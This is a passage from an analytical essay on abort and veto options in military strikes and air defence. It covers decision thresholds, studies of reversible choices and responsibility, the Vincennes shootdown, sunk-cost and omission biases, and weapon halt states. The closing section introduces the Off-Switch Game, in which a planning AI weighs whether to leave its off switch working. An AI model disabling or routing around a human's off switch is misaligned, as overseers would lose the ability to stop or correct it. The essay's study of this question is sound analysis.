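If a wrong attack does nine times as much harm as a sound one does good, a commander without an abort option needs to be more than 90 per cent sure of the target for an attack to be worthwhile. An abort option that stops 80 per cent of wrong attacks lowers that threshold to 64 per cent. A commander who is 65 per cent sure then has a reason to attack, but the expected gain is only 2 per cent of the benefit of a sound attack.

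If the abort really catches only 20 per cent of wrong attacks, the same order has an expected value of about −1.87B. The correct threshold is then 0.88, barely lower than with no abort. The invented figures used earlier for a hurried veto gave a *q* of 10 per cent, which would put the threshold at 0.89.

Suppose a commander has 200 possible targets. Half have a 95 per cent chance each of being valid, and the other half have a 70 per cent chance each.

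| Abort | Targets attacked | Valid targets hit | Wrong attacks completed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Surer 100 | 95 | 5 | 50B |
| Catches 80% | All 200 | 165 | 7 | 102B |
| Catches 20% | All 200 | 165 | 28 | −87B |
| Catches 20% | Surer 100 | 95 | 4 | 59B |

Even the good abort option leads to two more wrong attacks than having no abort option, because the commander now attacks targets that would otherwise have been left alone. This is a large improvement by the commander's own values, but it may not be by the values of the people who live near the second hundred targets.

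Commanders are likely to overestimate *q* because errors caught by an abort are easier to see than errors it misses. Suppose operators stop two wrong attacks out of ten, and investigators later discover only one of the other eight. The recorded catch rate is then two out of three, or 67 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. A commander who trusted the record would set the threshold at 0.75 instead of 0.88.

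An abort may also stop sound attacks. If *f* is the share of sound attacks it wrongly stops, the threshold is

**p > (1 − q)H / ((1 − f)B + (1 − q)H)**

If *q* stays at 0.8 and the operator wrongly aborts one in ten sound attacks, the threshold rises from 0.64 to 0.67. If the operator wrongly aborts half of them, it rises to 0.78. If the operator stops sound and wrong attacks at the same rate, the threshold returns to 0.90, whatever that rate is. So the option to abort justifies a lower threshold only if the operator can tell sound attacks from wrong ones better than the commander could at the start. That usually takes new information, such as a closer image of a house from an approaching drone.

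The formula treats calling off a sound attack as no worse than never ordering it. In practice, the aborted attack may have used up an interceptor or warned the enemy, and accounting for that would raise the threshold further.

Cold War commanders could send up bombers on a warning too weak to justify launching missiles, because under positive control the bombers turned back unless ordered to continue. The stop did not depend on anyone noticing an error in time, so *q*, the chance that it would work, was high. A commander has much less reason to act on a weak warning when the stop depends on an operator who has 18 seconds to use a veto.

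### Choices people can take back

Psychologists have studied reversible choices mainly with decorative items such as photographs. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught students to print photographs and asked each of them to give up one of two prints. Only some could swap the prints over the next few days. Compared with students who could swap, those whose choice was final grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the one they had given up. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

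This measures how people feel after a choice, whereas the question here is how readily a commander makes one. But the students in the photography study knew beforehand whether they could change their minds, and Gilbert and Ebert acknowledged that those facing a final choice might have chosen more carefully.

This was a flaw for their purposes, so they removed it in a second experiment, where students chose an art poster and only then learned whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster about 0.7 places higher on average, while those who could exchange it had hardly changed their ranking. A commander knows about the abort before ordering the attack, so the second experiment leaves out the effect that matters most here, that of knowing beforehand.

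Later research mostly agrees that reversible choices leave people less satisfied and more regretful, according to the review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016). One exception comes from a poster experiment by Shiner, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*. People who always look for the best option were happier when they could change their minds, while people who settle for a good enough option preferred the outcome of a final choice.

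People may still take care over reversible choices. In a series of studies, *How decision reversibility affects motivation* found that reversible decisions strengthened people's concern with avoiding mistakes more than their interest in gains. The subtitle of *Reversible decisions* (2013), which describes the grass as greener on the other side and "very brown over here", suggests that people keep finding fault with what they chose. An operator who keeps looking for problems with an attack after ordering it should catch more errors, which would raise *q*.

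Having the option to abort may make it harder to concentrate. In one of two experiments in *Keeping one's options open*, leaving a decision open reduced people's working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds. If the same happens in a control room, an operator watching six drones that could all still be recalled would have less attention for each than an operator whose decisions were final.

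People also pay to keep options they do not need. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had players earn money by clicking inside virtual rooms. In one version, a room's door shrank each time a player clicked elsewhere and disappeared after 15 such clicks. Players wasted so many clicks reopening doors that their earnings fell by 15 per cent, and they kept doing it even when reopening a door also cost money. Shin's *Three essays in marketing* reports initial evidence that players did this more because they disliked losing options than because they wanted flexibility.

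In the original game, players lost more by keeping the doors open than they could gain from it. Some switching between rooms could be sensible, though, because a player who returns to a neglected room may learn something about it. *When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009) treats a variant of the game as a dilemma between exploring the options and exploiting the best one found so far.

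The option a commander stands to lose is often the chance to attack, as when a truck may drive into a tunnel within minutes. Launching a drone that can turn back lets the commander put off the decision to attack for a while, but waiting to launch may mean losing the chance. Someone who dislikes losing options might therefore launch too early, much as traders may hurry to sell if they expect a market halt. The door game makes this plausible but did not test it, since none of the choices in the game could hurt anyone.

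### Better brakes and faster driving

The idea that the option to abort encourages attacks resembles *risk compensation*, the tendency to take less care when a safety measure makes an activity seem safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had offset the benefits of compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. The closest parallel to an abort is a brake. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less cautiously.

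Critics accept that people sometimes respond to safety measures by taking more risks, but doubt that this usually cancels out the benefit. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that wider seat belt use in the United States reduced road deaths. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers were killing more pedestrians or cyclists.

Commanders differ from drivers in ways that could make risk compensation stronger. A driver who brakes too late may die, while most of the harm from a late abort falls on other people. Taxi drivers also use their brakes all day and learn how well they work, but a commander may order an abort once in a career and have little idea how often it would succeed. On the other hand, rules of engagement and legal advisers can keep commanders from becoming more willing to start an attack, and taxi drivers have no similar check on their decisions.

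None of the research on reversible choices, closing doors or road safety involved weapons. It gives reason to expect that the option to abort could make people more willing to start an attack, but it cannot show how much more willing, or whether trained officers would behave like the students and drivers studied.

### Who feels responsible

A commander might also order an attack more readily if it felt less like a personal act. Psychologists call the feeling of causing something through one's own voluntary action the *sense of agency*. They often measure it through *intentional binding*, the tendency for people to perceive a shorter gap between an action and its effect when they act voluntarily than when they are passive. Volunteers press a key, hear a tone and estimate the interval. Shorter estimates indicate a stronger sense of agency.

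Automation tends to weaken people's sense of agency. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2012 flight-simulator experiment in which this sense fell as automation increased. In another 2012 experiment, people whom a computer helped to point and click kept their sense of control up to a certain level of assistance. A 2021 study again found a decline, and suggested that mental workload also played a part.

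Salatino and colleagues then ran a pilot for their later work with 15-second and four-second deadlines. They gave 31 Belgian cadets a simplified radar screen that showed groups of allied troops and, in two-thirds of the trials, one enemy. If the cadets left the enemy alone, five allies would die. In the hard trials, an attack would remove the enemy but carry a 10 to 50 per cent chance of killing 10, 20 or 30 allies.

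Every cadet worked with three levels of help. The lowest level marked the area on the screen where an attack might hit allies. The middle level added a scale showing the risk to them. The highest level replaced the scale with a recommendation on whether to attack.

| Help | Felt responsibility, from −100 to 100 | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Danger area marked | 84.1 | 94.1% |
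| Danger area and risk scale | 71.7 | 92.6% |
| Danger area and recommendation | 58.6 | 95.8% |

The cadets' felt responsibility fell by 25 points between the lowest and highest levels of help, although they made every decision themselves. The researchers had expected attacks to increase as a result, but found no significant change. The cadets' estimates of the interval before the tone did not change significantly either.

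The task may have limited how much feelings could influence the attack rate. Anyone who minimised expected deaths would have attacked in seven of the 15 kinds of hard trial and been indifferent in one, a rate of 47 to 53 per cent. The cadets attacked in 54 per cent of these trials. The pilot had only 31 cadets, so it could also have missed a modest effect. But the later experiment also found lower felt responsibility with no reported change in attacks. Feeling less responsible therefore does not seem enough to make people attack more often.

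The pilot study came close to testing an abort. After each choice, the cadets had to press the same key again to confirm it or the other key to change it, so every attack began with a short hold. But every trial included this step, and the reported results do not include how often anyone used it to change a decision.

It is also unclear whether having a veto makes a person feel more or less responsible. The machine in Brussels only advised. If people feel less responsible when a machine recommends an attack, they might feel even less so when the machine starts the attack and they merely let it continue. But a person with a veto also makes the final decision, and may feel more responsible for that reason than someone who approved one step among many.

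Researchers cannot easily use intentional binding to answer this, because an operator who lets an attack proceed performs no action, so there is no interval between action and outcome to measure. Researchers would have to ask operators how responsible they felt, and some would give the answer they thought an officer should give.

The option to abort may also leave neither the commander nor the operator feeling responsible for an attack. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe *moral buffering*, in which people avoid guilt by leaving a decision to a machine or sharing it with others in the organisation. An abort option gives them another way to do this, because the commander can order a doubtful attack believing the operator will stop it if something is wrong, while the operator lets it proceed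 believing the commander must have checked.

### What Australian cadets did with AI labels

People who fear that machines erode responsibility assume that users pay attention to the machines. Dobos and colleagues tested part of that assumption with 81 Australian cadets. Each cadet played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadet could shoot or hold fire. Some clips included labels for what was on the screen, like those a target-recognition program would produce, and some of these labels were wrong.

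The labels had no significant effect. After finding this with the first 54 cadets, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27, thinking that people might rely on labels more when they could not see well. Correct decisions fell from 78 to 69 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

The object the stranger carried mattered far more. In one set of clear clips, the researchers' model gave a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision when a person in military clothing held a rifle, and a 32 per cent chance when he held an oddly shaped camera. Most cadets shot the person with the camera, and in the blurred clips the chance of a correct decision about him was only 20 per cent.

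The Australian Army Research Centre nevertheless concludes that the cadets hesitated to shoot. For the clear clips, it reports accuracy of 96 per cent for holding fire and 69 per cent for shooting, and it interprets each percentage as how often the cadets made that choice when it was right. That interpretation conflicts with what happened to the person with the camera. The figures make more sense as how often the cadets were right when they chose to hold fire or to shoot. Combined with the overall accuracy, they then imply that the cadets shot in about two-thirds of the clear clips, although only half of the scenarios included a weapon. On this reading, the cadets were too ready to shoot.

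Dobos and colleagues suggest the cadets ignored the labels because they had been warned that some were wrong, or because people trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar tool. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing a mistake. This is the opposite of automation bias, at least in a task where people could see the target themselves.

The null result is less firm for the blurred clips, because only 27 people saw them. In one comparison, the model's estimate of the share of correct decisions was 87 per cent with wrong labels and 70 per cent with none, and even that difference was not statistically significant. A larger experiment might find that labels matter when the picture is poor.

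The Australian experiment did not measure responsibility, and the Australian Army Research Centre left for future work the question of whether people use AI to shift blame when the stakes are high. The experiment also did not include an abort option, since a shot ended the clip.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer much of this with a task like the one in Brussels. Participants would make the same decision about whether to attack, with and without a later chance to abort, and researchers would record that first decision separately from what followed. If they recorded only completed attacks, the option to abort might seem to have no effect even if it made people more willing to start an attack, because it could also help them stop more mistaken ones.

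A test would have to use uncertain targets. If the harm of a wrong attack is again nine times the benefit of a right one, an abort that catches 80 per cent of wrong attacks should change decisions only when the chance of a valid target is between 0.64 and 0.90. The Brussels experiments included many cases in which an attack was clearly right or clearly wrong, and such cases would not reveal any effect.

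An experiment with three groups would be enough to tell whether people who can abort attack more readily for good reason or because they overrate the abort. One group would have no abort, another an abort that catches 80 per cent of wrong attacks, and the third one that catches 20 per cent. Participants would practise with the abort and estimate how well it works before making their decisions. With a target that is 70 per cent likely to be valid, only people with the good abort have reason to attack. If people with the poor abort attack as often as they do, they are overrating it, and the gap between their estimates and the true 20 per cent would show by how much.

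Such an experiment would need more people than the Brussels experiments did. If the option to abort raised the share who attacked such a target from 50 to 65 per cent, and each person made one decision, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if each person made several decisions.

Another group could decide whether to attack, knowing that someone else can abort the attack. If they set a lower threshold for attacking than people who can abort it themselves, even though both aborts work equally well, the likely cause is shared responsibility. The researchers could then ask the people in charge of the abort how carefully they thought the attacker had checked the target.

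## How countdowns, anchoring and sunk costs affect the decision to stop

By the time a person decides whether to abort an attack, the machine has usually classified the target and the crew has put work into the attack. Under veto control, a countdown is also running. Psychologists have found several reasons why people carry on in such circumstances. Most of their evidence comes from decisions about investments, purchases and medical cases, and none of their explanations fully fits the best-documented military case, in which an American cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988.

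### What a countdown changes

A countdown gives the operator a deadline and fixes what will happen if the operator does not act by then. The operator needs a reason to stop the attack under veto control, or to approve it under consent control.

Under veto control, the deadline also gives an operator in doubt good reason to keep watching the track, because an abort after 12 seconds works as well as one after two. But aborting takes time, so waiting for more evidence adds almost no risk of being too late early in the countdown and a great deal near the end. If, for example, pressing the button and getting the signal to the weapon takes three seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second, an operator who starts with five seconds left will be too late about 2 per cent of the time. With four seconds left, this rises to 16 per cent, and with three, to 50 per cent.

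Four tendencies might keep the operator from stopping an attack, and each predicts that something different will change the decision.

| Tendency | Why the person lets the attack continue | What should change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The first classification affects how they read later evidence | Which information comes first |
| Sunk-cost effect | Stopping would waste what they have already spent | How much they have spent |
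| Plan continuation | They are following a plan and miss signs that it no longer fits | Whether they have a plan, and how abruptly conditions change |
| Preference for harm by omission | Harm from doing nothing seems less bad than harm from acting | What happens if they do nothing |

Of these biases, only the preference for harm by omission depends on the default. It favours the attack under veto control and holding back under consent control. The sunk-cost effect and plan continuation favour an attack that is under way in either arrangement, as does anchoring if the first classification was "hostile".

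### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people on board, over the Persian Gulf. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which reconstructed the decision from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony (Fogarty, 1988, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*). The Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport.

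| Time (GMT) | Nautical miles from ship | Recorded altitude (feet) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | Sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Reported a military code and tagged the aircraft as an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
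| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | Held fire |
| 06:53 | 14 | 12,000 | Reported that it was descending; the captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | Launched two missiles |

The first label came from a standing order that American forces in the Gulf class every aircraft leaving Iran as an assumed enemy. The F-14 label was a mistake. An operator had pointed his identification equipment at the airport when the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. He then read a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, but the code probably came from an aircraft still on the ground. The ship's main computer held only a civilian code for the airliner throughout.

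Contrary evidence did little to change the label. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the plane might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. The airliner kept climbing inside a commercial air corridor 20 miles wide and never descended before the missiles hit it. In the last minute, however, the petty officer who coordinated tactical information reported that it was losing altitude, and three others on watch believed the same.

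Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the discrepancy. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. They made this diagnosis in retrospect, having arrived after the hearings had closed. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had read out the range, which really was falling, and his listeners had taken it for altitude. At 12 nautical miles the airliner was at 12,370 feet, so "twelve" alone could have meant either.

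The crew's later recollections seemed to support the error. Several people recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the ship reported that figure to its superiors. The airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles struck it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially told the public that the plane had been diving and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted both claims, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

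Senior officers disagreed about how much the F-14 label mattered. In his endorsement of the inquiry, Crowe argued that even without it, the airliner would have been an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also doubted that the reports of a descent were decisive. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last of those reports might have been pivotal. Fogarty believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. If Crowe was right, the standing order did more harm than the misread code, and correcting the code alone might not have prevented the shootdown.

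Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles, but when the aircraft got there he waited, because his sensors had picked up no radar signals to confirm its first classification as a fighter. He wanted to shoot before it came much closer than ten miles, so distance served as his countdown. At about 380 knots, the airliner needed 95 seconds to get from 20 miles to ten. The wait gave Rogers time to get more information, but he received a false report that the aircraft was descending.

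The ship's warnings also made firing the default unless the airliner's pilot turned away. He was busy with the climb and air traffic control, and was probably not listening to the distress frequency. The ship's crew took his silence as evidence that he was hostile.

The crew put much of their effort in the last two minutes into getting the weapon to fire. One operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times while a colleague struggled to complete the authorisation. The first missile left 17 seconds after Rogers turned the firing key. During that time an operator asked for and received confirmation that the order was genuine, but nobody used this check to ask again whether the target had been correctly identified.

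About 18 miles away, the captain of USS Sides had also heard the aircraft reported as an F-14 but judged it no threat to his ship. He based this partly on its course, the lack of radar signals and the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships. However, the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not flying towards it, so the comparison cannot show what Rogers would have done without the F-14 label.

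### When late information weighs more

If people simply clung to their first impression, early evidence would always count for more than late evidence. A formula that uses the odds that a track is hostile helps show when early evidence would count for more. In this formula, the strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is if the track is hostile than if it is friendly.

**new odds = old odds × strength^w**

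The weight *w* is 1 for someone who gives the evidence its due, 0 for someone who explains it away, and more than 1 for someone who overreacts. Suppose the odds that a track is hostile start even, and one sign should multiply them by four while another should divide them by four. A person's final estimate then depends on how they treat whichever sign comes second.

| Treatment of the later sign | Hostile sign first | Friendly sign first |
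|---|---|---|
| Proper weight (*w* = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Explained away (*w* = 0) | 80% | 20% |
| Double weight (*w* = 2) | 20% | 80% |

Experienced air-defence crews seem to be swayed sometimes by early information and sometimes by the latest. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes research with Patriot officers in a simulator at Fort Bliss, Texas. Individuals and two-person teams reached different conclusions from the same information when it arrived in a different order. The officers gave most weight to early items when they could explain away the most recent one, and to the most recent item when they could not.

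Doctors in one study gave more weight to information they read later. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), family physicians read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a passing neurological problem and a normal brain scan. They thought a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, was less likely when the cancer history came at the end of the case instead of the beginning. Both experienced and less experienced physicians did this.

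Adelman's account fits the Vincennes better than simple anchoring does. The crew could explain away nearly every sign that the aircraft was civilian. Crowe argued that an attacker might send a civilian code or use an air corridor as cover, and Rogers knew that an F-14 could approach with its radar off. A late, false report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship was much harder to reconcile with an airliner on its way to Dubai. The crew could therefore keep the early label despite several accurate signs against it, then become more confident in it because of that report. This is weak evidence for Adelman's account, though, because it is a single case explained after the event. Adelman's officers were also not deciding whether to abort.

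The option a person currently favours may influence their judgement more than the one they started with. Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, studied people's tendency to read new information as support for the option they currently prefer. In an experiment with 515 participants, this distortion was similar in size across five kinds of hypothetical risky choice, including gambles and song downloads. If it also occurs in control rooms, an operator who changes their assessment from "friendly" to "hostile" should then start to read new evidence as support for "hostile".

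Experience may help people notice when to reconsider. The U.S. Army Research Institute had groups of soldiers assess a threat and then interrupt the scenario whenever new information changed their minds. Experienced groups were more likely to interrupt when the most useful information was present, but only in familiar scenarios. Time pressure did not make any of the groups reassess sooner. These soldiers were revising an opinion, not halting an attack, but the finding that experience helped only in familiar scenarios is relevant to the Vincennes. Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean, whereas more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area.

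### Sunk costs over weeks and over minutes

Sunk costs had little to do with what happened on the Vincennes, since the crew had known about the aircraft for only a few minutes. The effect is more plausible when a commander is deciding whether to call off a strike that a staff has spent weeks preparing. Calling it off would seem to waste their work, even though the time they spent can't be recovered either way.

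In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw showed that people put more resources into a failing project when they had chosen it themselves. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, explains that people who suffer a setback can often hope to recover their losses by committing more, which may start a cycle. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer studied a simpler case, asking people to imagine that they had paid for two ski trips on the same weekend and expected to prefer the cheaper one. The higher price of the other trip still made people more likely to choose it.

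Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined about 100 such results. They separated *progress decisions*, about whether to invest more in an unfinished project, from *utilization decisions*, about whether to use something already paid for. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations.

| Decision | Effect size | 95% range | After a longer delay |
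|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.62 | Larger, if the delay is long |
| Utilization | 0.58 | 0.36 to 0.80 | Smaller |
| Both together | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 | Depends on the kind of decision |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.44 means the average person with sunk costs is more inclined to continue than 67 per cent of people without them. Training in economics did not significantly reduce the effect, but older people showed less of it in utilization decisions. Results varied widely, and some careful studies found no effect. In one computer game, players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, and most of them ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging.

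The decision to abort during a countdown resembles both a progress decision and a utilization decision. The benefit of the attack depends on completing it, as with an unfinished project, but letting it continue requires no further investment, as with a ski trip already paid for. The sunk-cost effect grows with time in progress decisions and fades with time in utilization decisions. A two-minute countdown may therefore be too short for much of an effect to develop if the choice is more like a progress decision, whereas the effect should be strongest right after the spending if it is more like a utilization decision.

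In the typical case of escalation of commitment, people have invested in a goal, receive negative feedback, and must then choose whether to go on (Brockner, 1992). An operator facing a mistaken radar track may receive no such feedback. A missile still on its launcher is also not a sunk cost, since stopping the attack saves it.

The operator has mainly put in mental effort, and there is only weak evidence that this discourages people from stopping as money already spent does. Bogdanov (2026) reports that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an earlier finding of a sunk-cost effect for mental work. Sunk costs therefore give little reason to expect that a Phalanx crew that has watched a track for 20 seconds will fail to abort when it should. There is more reason to expect this of the planners of a long operation, because in the last two minutes they are still thinking about everything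 invested over the preceding weeks.

Being nearly finished may make people more reluctant to stop than having spent a lot does. Several researchers have argued that experiments on sunk costs often confuse the two, because a project that has used 90 per cent of its budget is usually also close to completion. Sleesman (2012) treated as open questions how much each contributes and whether people escalate their commitment only when they are responsible for the original decision. A countdown makes the two harder to separate, because each passing second brings the attack closer to completion. If people dislike leaving things unfinished, they should be least willing to stop near zero, even when almost nothing has been spent on the attack.

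Moral reasons to stop may weaken the sunk-cost effect. Hamzagic and Krettenauer (2025), in *Honesty and fairness reduce the sunk-cost effect*, found that people were less likely to continue investing when doing so would be dishonest or unfair. A commander who learns that civilians are near a target has a stronger moral reason to stop than most people in these experiments. But the commander may also feel an obligation to the soldiers who took risks to find the target, which would make stopping harder.

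### Plan continuation and a strike called off

People can persist with a plan even when sunk costs don't influence them. The plan guides what they look for and do next, so they may overlook signs that the reasons for it no longer hold. Researchers often study this in pilots who continue an unstable landing approach. People are more likely to persist when conditions change gradually, because no single piece of news seems serious enough to justify stopping. For example, a commander who would order an attack only when at least 90 per cent sure of the target might start at 94 per cent, then receive five reports that each lower that confidence by two points. The commander's confidence would fall to 84 per cent, too low to order the attack, without any obvious moment to call it off.

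On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets in response. The next morning he wrote on Twitter that he had stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him it would probably kill 150 people. He considered that disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

Accounts differ on how far the attack had gone. The New York Times reported that planes were in the air and ships in position when the order to stand down came, though nobody had fired a missile. Trump told NBC that no planes had taken off and that he had not yet given final approval. If the Times was right, Trump recalled forces already carrying out an attack. In his own account, he refused when officers came for his approval, so the strike would also not have happened if he had done nothing.

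Accounts of his motive also conflict. John Bolton, then his national security adviser, wrote in his 2020 memoir that Trump had already approved the strike and that the casualty figure came from a White House lawyer. Bolton, who wanted the attack, thought the figure unreliable and the reversal irrational. Others have pointed to advice Trump received from outside the government against a war with Iran. These explanations are compatible, since a president who was already reluctant might have welcomed a reason to stop.

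On any of these accounts, Trump stopped the strike late, after hours of preparation. That counts against the idea that sunk costs or an adopted plan make people unable to turn back, but not against a weaker tendency to continue. Trump also had advantages that a weapons operator lacks. He could stop the strike without justifying himself to a superior, he did not have to detect an error on a screen, and somebody brought him a new fact that was easy to understand. If Bolton is right about the quality of the estimate, this is also another case of a late piece of information outweighing much of what came before it, though here it spared the people the strike would have killed.

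### Harm by doing nothing

People often judge harm they cause more severely than equal harm they allow. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron reported that many people would refuse to vaccinate a child if the vaccine could kill, even when the disease was more likely to kill the child. Critics of such experiments say the preference may be reasonable, because law and custom usually hold people more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to prevent.

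This preference should work differently under veto and consent control. As before, let *p* be the chance that a track is friendly, *F* the harm of shooting it down and *L* the harm of letting a hostile one through. Suppose that harm caused by acting counts λ times as much as harm caused by doing nothing. Under veto control, the operator stops the attack if

**p × F > λ × (1 − p) × L**

Under consent control, the operator approves the attack only if

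**(1 − p) × L > λ × p × F**

With equal harms and λ = 1, the operator allows an attack whenever the track is more likely hostile than friendly, under both veto and consent control. With λ = 2, the operator stops an attack under veto control only if the probability that the track is friendly is above 67 per cent, but refuses to approve one under consent control if that probability is above 33 per cent. Between those figures, the same operator with the same evidence would let the attack proceed under veto control but refuse to approve it under consent control.

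A previous bad outcome can reverse the preference for inaction. In a 2002 study by Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues, participants compared two football coaches who both lost a match, one after changing the team and one after leaving it alone. When participants knew that both teams had also lost their previous match, most thought the coach who had changed nothing would feel more regret, and only 31 per cent chose the coach who had made changes.

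The Vincennes crew had in mind the attack on the frigate USS Stark in the same waters in May 1987, when missiles from an Iraqi aircraft killed 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired back. Commanders then issued clearer rules stressing that a captain need not wait for the first shot. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision. A captain who remembered it might well have expected to regret holding fire more than firing. Under consent control, that expectation would remove some of the caution that the default of not firing usually provides.

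### Separating the four effects

No published experiment seems to have tested how a visible countdown affects the decision to abort. The Brussels studies varied how long participants had to choose, but participants did not have to decide whether to stop an attack already under way.

A suitable experiment could use a simulated air-defence system that classifies a track and prepares to fire over one minute. Fifteen seconds before the end, evidence would arrive that the track is probably friendly. Researchers would vary four things independently:

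- whether the "hostile" label comes before or after the other evidence, to test anchoring
- how many points the participant has already spent on following the track, to test the sunk-cost effect
- whether the participant has drawn up a plan to attack or takes over without one, to test plan continuation
- whether the system fires or cancels at zero, to test the preference for harm by omission

Spending points must not bring the attack closer to completion, or the experiment would again confound the effect of sunk costs with that of progress. The label must also give the same information in either position, so that a participant who weighed everything properly would reach the same conclusion both times.

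To test the effect of a visible countdown, half the participants would see the seconds remaining on the screen, while the others would have the same amount of time but learn its length through practice. Testing both groups under veto and consent control would make the result easier to interpret. If a visible clock mainly hurries people into pressing a button, it should increase aborts under veto control and approvals under consent control. If it mainly makes the outcome seem settled, it should reduce both.

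Participants who let an attack continue may have chosen to do so, failed to notice the new evidence, or run out of time. Researchers could not separate these explanations by adding a "continue" button, because continuing would then require an action and the preference for harm by omission could no longer affect the choice. Eye tracking and a question after each trial would be less intrusive ways to tell the explanations apart.

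Five features with two settings each produce 32 versions. One person could complete them all in about half an hour if the machine were wrong every time, but participants would then soon learn to stop everything. If one attack in ten were mistaken, the same person would need 320 trials and more than five hours, so researchers would have to divide the versions among many people. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as large as the 0.44 that Roth and colleagues found for progress decisions, they would need about 80 people in each of two groups. If the effect over one minute were half as large, they would need about 320 in each group.

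## How automated systems act when they can be halted

After a person decides to stop an attack, the result depends on how the machine responds. Most weapons in service follow fixed rules, so the effect of a halt depends on the state they stop in and which parts keep running. Software that chooses its own actions to reach a goal is less predictable, because a halt may keep it from reaching that goal. Armed forces may also use language models to advise on whether to continue or back down, and researchers have begun to measure what the models recommend.

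### The state a machine stops in

A command stops a ship's gun by opening a circuit or ending a program. The gun has no process for comparing the importance of the command with that of the target. The crew still needs to know what the gun and everything connected to it will do afterwards. A *safe halt state* is a condition in which a machine can remain after stopping without causing new harm.

A gun can stop firing while its radar keeps tracking, so the crew can resume quickly if the object turns out to be a missile after all. An interceptor in flight cannot wait, so its crew can only destroy it or let it continue. Even a machine that can wait can often be held only briefly. If a hovering drone has 12 minutes of battery left and needs 7 to fly home, its operator can hold it for 5. After that, the drone can no longer get back, and the operator has to attack or find somewhere to crash it.

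Stopping one part of a system can leave the rest running. In 2003, American commanders put Patriot launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. If the standby order had also switched the computers to semi-automatic mode, someone would have had to approve the launch that destroyed the Navy F/A-18. Needing approval would also have delayed a launch against a real ballistic missile.

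Aborting an attack is harder when weapons are networked. Two ships, for example, might share tracking data and a program that assigns targets. If an operator on the first ship recognises a friendly jet and aborts, the program still has the jet labelled "hostile" with no weapon engaging it, so it assigns the jet to the second ship. An abort in such a network has to apply to the target as well as to the weapon. Shutting down both ships' weapons would also save the jet, but it would leave the ships undefended against any missiles arriving at the same time.

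### The off-switch game

A program that plans its own actions may treat a possible halt as one more obstacle. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when such a program would have a reason to leave its off switch working. Their model has one robot and one person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure whether the action it has in mind is good or bad for them. It moves first and has three choices:

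- act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average. If the robot instead waits for a person who always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.9 on average. Waiting is worth more because the person's choice reflects information the robot lacks.

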